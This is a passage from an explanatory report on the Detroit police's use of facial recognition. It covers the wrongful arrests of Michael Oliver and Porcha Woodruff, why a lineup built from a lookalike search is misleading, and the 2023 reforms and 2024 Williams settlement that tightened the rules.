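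Opponents gave different reasons. Castañeda-López said she would not put efficiency ahead of people who might suffer discrimination. Mayor, the ACLU lawyer, warned of "ruinous liability." After the vote, Tlaib tweeted that facial recognition was racist and that she could not believe leaders of a majority-Black city wanted to keep it. Petty said a predominantly Black council had "squashed a Black city."

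Supporters spoke mostly about victims of crime. Councilmember James Tate said that many people did not feel safe and wanted the police to have every available tool. Before voting yes, he also cited Craig's 96 percent figure and asked how the software had helped the people who had to make up for its errors, according to Governing's *Detroit Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition Software*.

The police partly answered his question. Captain Aric Tosqui said the department had used the technology 106 times that year, and that it had produced 64 matches and helped with 12 arrests, but he did not say how many of the matches were correct. If a "match" was a name that analysts passed to a detective, they were sending one in 60 percent of searches, twice the share Craig had reported to Congress in January. Analysts may have had better pictures or become less strict.

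The city owned the software permanently, and officials had said before the meeting that the police would keep using it whatever the council decided, which Castañeda-López called "flawed" and "dangerous." The police said a no vote would have left them with the same software but no upgrades, making it less reliable over time.

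## Further wrongful arrests and stricter rules, 2020 to 2026

The council's vote kept the software in use under Directive 307.5, which the department had said would prevent another arrest like Williams's. Two more wrongful arrests became public, Michael Oliver's in July 2020 and Porcha Woodruff's in August 2023. Oliver's arrest predated the directive, but Woodruff's came after it and was followed by much stricter rules.

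### Michael Oliver

Detroit police jailed Oliver, a Black man in his twenties accused of snatching a teacher's phone, for more than two days in the summer of 2019. The fullest account is in *Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2021), written by his lawyers, Robinson and Associates. The city contested his claims.

In May 2019 the teacher was sitting in his car outside his school, filming a large crowd of students. A man in a red hoodie reached in and grabbed the phone, then threw it away when students shouted that the victim was a teacher, but the recording survived. The teacher told the first officers that he recognized the thief as a former student, possibly named Terry. He later named a current student who had been standing next to the thief.

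The case went to Donald Bussa, the detective who also handled the Williams case. According to the complaint, he never looked for Terry or contacted the student. He took a still from the shaky video, with the top of the thief's head cropped out, and asked the Crime Intelligence Unit to run a facial recognition search on it. The search produced Oliver's photo. Another investigator showed the teacher six photos, and the teacher picked Oliver's. But Oliver was not the former student, so the teacher's choice contradicted what he had told the police at the scene.

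Bussa wrote in his warrant request of 5 June that facial recognition "came back with a hit." He used the same phrase about Williams eight weeks later. The complaint alleges that his request did not mention Terry or the tattoos on Oliver's arms, which the thief did not have.

Police in the suburb of Ferndale stopped Oliver on his way to work on 31 July, the day after Bussa wrote the request for Williams. No detective interviewed him. On 26 August a court moved the case toward trial. The prosecutor and Oliver's lawyer first compared the two pictures around 13 September. They saw two different men, and the case ended. Oliver had lost his job painting parts, and the arrest lengthened his probation for an unrelated offense.

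Directive 307.5 took effect six days later. If the department had then checked Bussa's other cases, it would probably have found the open warrant for Williams, whom officers did not arrest until January.

The first paragraph of the amended complaint in Oliver's lawsuit blames the arrest on the software and quotes Craig's 96 percent figure, but Craig's condition appears only four paragraphs later. The figure was not Oliver's best argument. The complaint does not give his place on the candidate list, and the detective already had a possible first name for the thief and a school to ask, so a search was hardly needed.

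The city argued in a March 2023 motion that a state court had already found probable cause and that a detective may rely on an eyewitness, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. It withdrew the motion a year later and paid Oliver $110,000. The federal court dismissed the case on 22 August 2024 without deciding whether the lineup had justified the arrest.

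### Porcha Woodruff

On 29 January 2023 an armed man robbed a Detroit driver of his car, phone and wallet. The driver had just spent several hours with a woman he did not know, and police suspected her of helping the robber. The next day a woman handed in the phone at a gas station, where a security camera filmed her. LaShauntia Oliver, the officer in charge of the case, sent stills from the video to the Crime Intelligence Unit.

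The probe image was not high-definition, and a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The search returned 73 candidates, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, a second analyst reviewed the choice, and a manager confirmed it.

Staff carried out the three-step check that Craig had presented to Congress as the safeguard, and they approved the wrong woman at every step. The limit to violent crimes did not prevent the error either, because the case was an armed carjacking. In March 2023 Craig testified that he believed Detroit's reviewers would stop a false match in a robbery case. They had failed to do so a few weeks earlier, although Woodruff had not yet sued.

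The court found no evidence of how the investigator had narrowed 73 candidates to one. The officer's expert witness cited the investigator's FBI-sponsored training but did not describe the method the investigator had used.

On 3 February another detective prepared a lineup with a 2015 mug shot of Woodruff, and the victim picked her. Unlike the contractor in the Williams case, he was an eyewitness, and he said he had been with the woman for hours. But he had also told police that he felt very tired after drinking with her and passed out. The officer had watched the video and strongly believed that the victim might not have known what was going on around him.

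Police had another lead, because both the victim and the man they caught driving the stolen car said the woman was called Trinidad. The man added that she was a Facebook friend of his. Woodruff's criminal record also listed a tattoo on her upper right arm, but the officer had seen none on the woman in the video. The officer requested a warrant the day after the lineup.

Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February, when she was eight months pregnant. The officer realized as soon as she saw Woodruff that Woodruff could not be the woman in the video. The officer told her superior, tried to reach the prosecutor and told the magistrate, but nobody canceled the warrant. Woodruff was released at 7 p.m. and went to a hospital, which treated her for contractions until about 3 a.m. The charges remained in place until 7 March.

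Woodruff lost her lawsuit on 5 August 2025, when Judge Judith Levy ruled for the officer, though Levy called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons." Because a warrant generally protects the officer who obtained it, Woodruff had to show that the officer had knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate about something that mattered. The officer had not known that Woodruff was pregnant or that the mug shot was eight years old. She did have the record of the tattoo, but it didn't give the tattoo's size or exact position. Levy thought that leaving it out might have been negligent but was not shown to be reckless. Woodruff's lawyer had also argued that a 15-minute drive to her home would have cleared her. Levy found no law that required the officer to investigate further when she knew of nothing that proved Woodruff innocent.

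Levy did not decide whether a facial recognition search can taint a lineup so badly that police lack probable cause, because Woodruff's lawyer declined to adopt that argument from the ACLU. She found the argument compelling, but added that the officer would probably have had qualified immunity because the officer had no warning from earlier cases. Qualified immunity shields officials from damages unless they break clearly established law.

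The lawyer, Ivan Land, said he planned to appeal (Michigan Public, 2025). According to Newsday, the city had offered to settle before the ruling, but the two sides did not agree.

### How a lineup compounds a false match

In all three cases, a search found a lookalike, and a witness then picked the lookalike from a lineup. Detectives treated the search result and the witness's choice as two pieces of evidence, although both were based mostly on the same resemblance.

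The ACLU argued in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of Woodruff, that her lineup was skewed because she, unlike the five fillers, had come from a search for lookalikes.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect from a lineup 60 percent of the time, and picks an innocent one 10 percent of the time when police suspected him for a reason unrelated to his face, such as a tip. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty. If the chance that he was guilty was 50 percent before the lineup, a pick raises it to about 86 percent.

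If a facial recognition search led police to an innocent suspect because he looks like the offender, a witness might pick him 50 percent of the time. The detective sees the same result as without a search. But the witness is then only 1.2 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one, so a pick raises an even chance of guilt to only about 55 percent.

Better software does not remove this problem. When the offender is not in the gallery, a better algorithm or a larger gallery tends to find a closer lookalike, who is harder for a witness to reject.

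By June 2024 there were at least three known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in Detroit, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The true number may be higher. The ACLU's brief cites a Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, which found that police routinely failed to tell defendants about the searches.

### The changes of 2023

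James White, who had defended Directive 307.5 in 2020, was police chief when Woodruff sued in August 2023. The department defended the software and blamed how a detective had handled the lineup, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*.

White conceded the method's main problem on 9 August, saying that presenting the person who looks most like the suspect could "taint the photo lineup." He also announced new rules requiring police to have other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime," Fortune (2024) reported.

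The department then revised its paperwork. A lead report form dated 6 December 2023 has a page where detectives must list their further investigation and two commanders must approve or deny an arrest. The Board of Police Commissioners approved revised directives on facial recognition and on lineups on 30 May 2024. Four weeks later, Williams's settlement made both directives enforceable in court.

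### The Williams settlement

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan approved the settlement on 28 June 2024. The city agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The other terms are in the court's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

Police may not arrest anyone or request a warrant based only on an investigative lead or on a lead plus a lineup. They need "additional independent reliable evidence," and two commanding officers must approve in writing. As written, the rule would have blocked all three warrants. The approval requirement also closes the gap that let a timekeeping sergeant approve the warrant request for Williams. The form has boxes for types of evidence including DNA, fingerprints, phone records and witness statements. Commanders still decide how much evidence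 is enough, and detectives do not have to check alibis. A detective could tick "witness statements" on the word of the same person who made the lineup identification, and a commander would have to notice that the evidence was not independent.

Before police hold a lineup after a facial recognition search, a supervisor must confirm that other reliable evidence points to the suspect. This is probably the most important requirement, because it stops a search from supplying both the suspect and the apparent confirmation. Only someone who saw the offender in person may view a lineup, which rules out a witness like Shinola's contractor. The investigator who presents the photos must not know which one shows the suspect and must show them one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness about the search. Police must also use photos taken around the time of the crime, so they cannot use an eight-year-old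 mug shot.

Another rule bars detectives from using a lineup that includes the photo the search found. This would have changed little for Williams and Woodruff, because their lineups already used different photos of them. Detectives must also avoid fillers who look too much like the suspect, so an innocent suspect who resembles the culprit can still stand out. Protection against wrongful arrest therefore depends on the independent evidence, and the supervisor judges whether it is good enough.

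The lead report must show the probe image before and after any editing and list whatever makes it unreliable. It must also give the date of the matching photo and of any other photos of the same person in the gallery. In Williams's case, those dates would have revealed that the match came from an old license photo while a newer one existed. Detectives must attach the report to any warrant request and, if anyone is charged, give it to the prosecutor.

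The report carries a longer warning than before, which says that any result is false if the offender is not in the gallery. But police had received a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests, according to the ACLU of Maryland. The facts about the image should be more useful, because a prosecutor or magistrate can check them against the picture.

The agreement requires police to tell the prosecutor, who was not a party to the lawsuit, about a facial recognition search. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* says only that this information "may be available" to the defense. Michigan Public overstated the requirement when it reported that police and prosecutors must tell defense lawyers about a search.

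Neither the directive nor the form requires the candidate's rank, the similarity score, or any conflicting result from a second algorithm. A prosecutor who received a report like the one on Williams would still not learn that Williams had ranked ninth on one list and was missing from the other. The department must also give the board weekly counts of searches and leads, and a yearly evaluation of how well the technology works. But the directive does not require it to count wrong leads or to measure how often the top-ranked candidate was right, the figure Craig had estimated.

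Examiners must reject an unsuitable probe image, but the directive sets no minimum image quality, such as a number of pixels between the eyes, so examiners still decide which images are suitable. They can still ask the state police for a wider search if a supervisor agrees.

Bussa had no training in how facial recognition works, according to the ACLU. Detectives who use it must now learn why image quality matters, how examiners compare faces and that studies have found the technology less accurate for people with darker skin. The department had a year to train detectives already in the job. The agreement does not require tests of how accurately examiners compare faces, though examiners made the first mistake in Williams's and Woodruff's cases.

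Within 180 days, the department's Civil Rights Division had to audit every case in which an arrest or a warrant followed a facial recognition lead. The audit covers searches logged since 22 February 2017, and arrests and warrants up to 10 August 2023, the day after White announced the new rules. If auditors find an arrest or warrant based only on a lead, or only on a lead and a lineup, the department must notify the prosecutor.

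A review like this in 2019 might have prevented Williams's arrest. But the department audits itself and decides what counts as independent evidence, and the agreement does not require it to publish the results or notify the people it arrested. The ACLU's Dan Korobkin had asked for such notice in 2020. The audit also relies on the Crime Intelligence Unit's log, so it can miss searches that detectives ran themselves with the state's tool.

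**Court supervision.** The court can enforce the agreement until 28 June 2028. Until then the department may not weaken the new protections, and it must show the ACLU any change it proposes to either directive. This addresses a weakness of the earlier reforms, which the department and the board could undo. But the agreement appoints no outside monitor, so someone has to discover a breach and bring it to the judge. After June 2028 the board can loosen the rules again.

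In a statement to Michigan Public about the settlement, the department said it had created a facial recognition policy with three independent sign-offs. Those sign-offs did not prevent Woodruff's wrongful arrest, so the requirement for other evidence is the more important reform.

### Regulate or ban

Williams welcomed the settlement, saying it made a repeat in Detroit "far less likely," according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, but he would still prefer that police not use facial recognition at all. The ACLU calls any police use of the technology "deeply problematic" but considers the Detroit terms the best in the nation for departments that insist on using it. Its lawyer Phil Mayor told reporters that police could still take a lead and do "old-fashioned police work" to see whether there was reason to suspect the person.

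Craig still wants police to have the technology. He spoke to the Associated Press for a June 2026 story about Kansas City, Missouri, which was preparing to put facial recognition cameras on public buses. The cameras would check passengers against lists of banned riders, missing persons and others (Associated Press, 2026). Detroit's directive forbids its police to use facial recognition on live video.

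In the Butler Eagle's version of the story, Craig said Detroit officials had felt the backlash and changed the rules but kept the program. He thought it would be a shame for cities to give up one of their best tools. When officials fail to build in strong policies and accountability, he said, "the knee jerk reaction is, 'Well, let's just ban it.'"

Woodruff's case weakens his argument but does not refute it. Detroit already had a detailed policy in 2023, but it mostly covered who could request a search and who approved the lead, and barely addressed the lineup. The later rules address the lineup directly. A ban would have prevented all three arrests, but Detroit would also have lost whatever help the searches provide in solving robberies and killings, which the number of leads does not measure.
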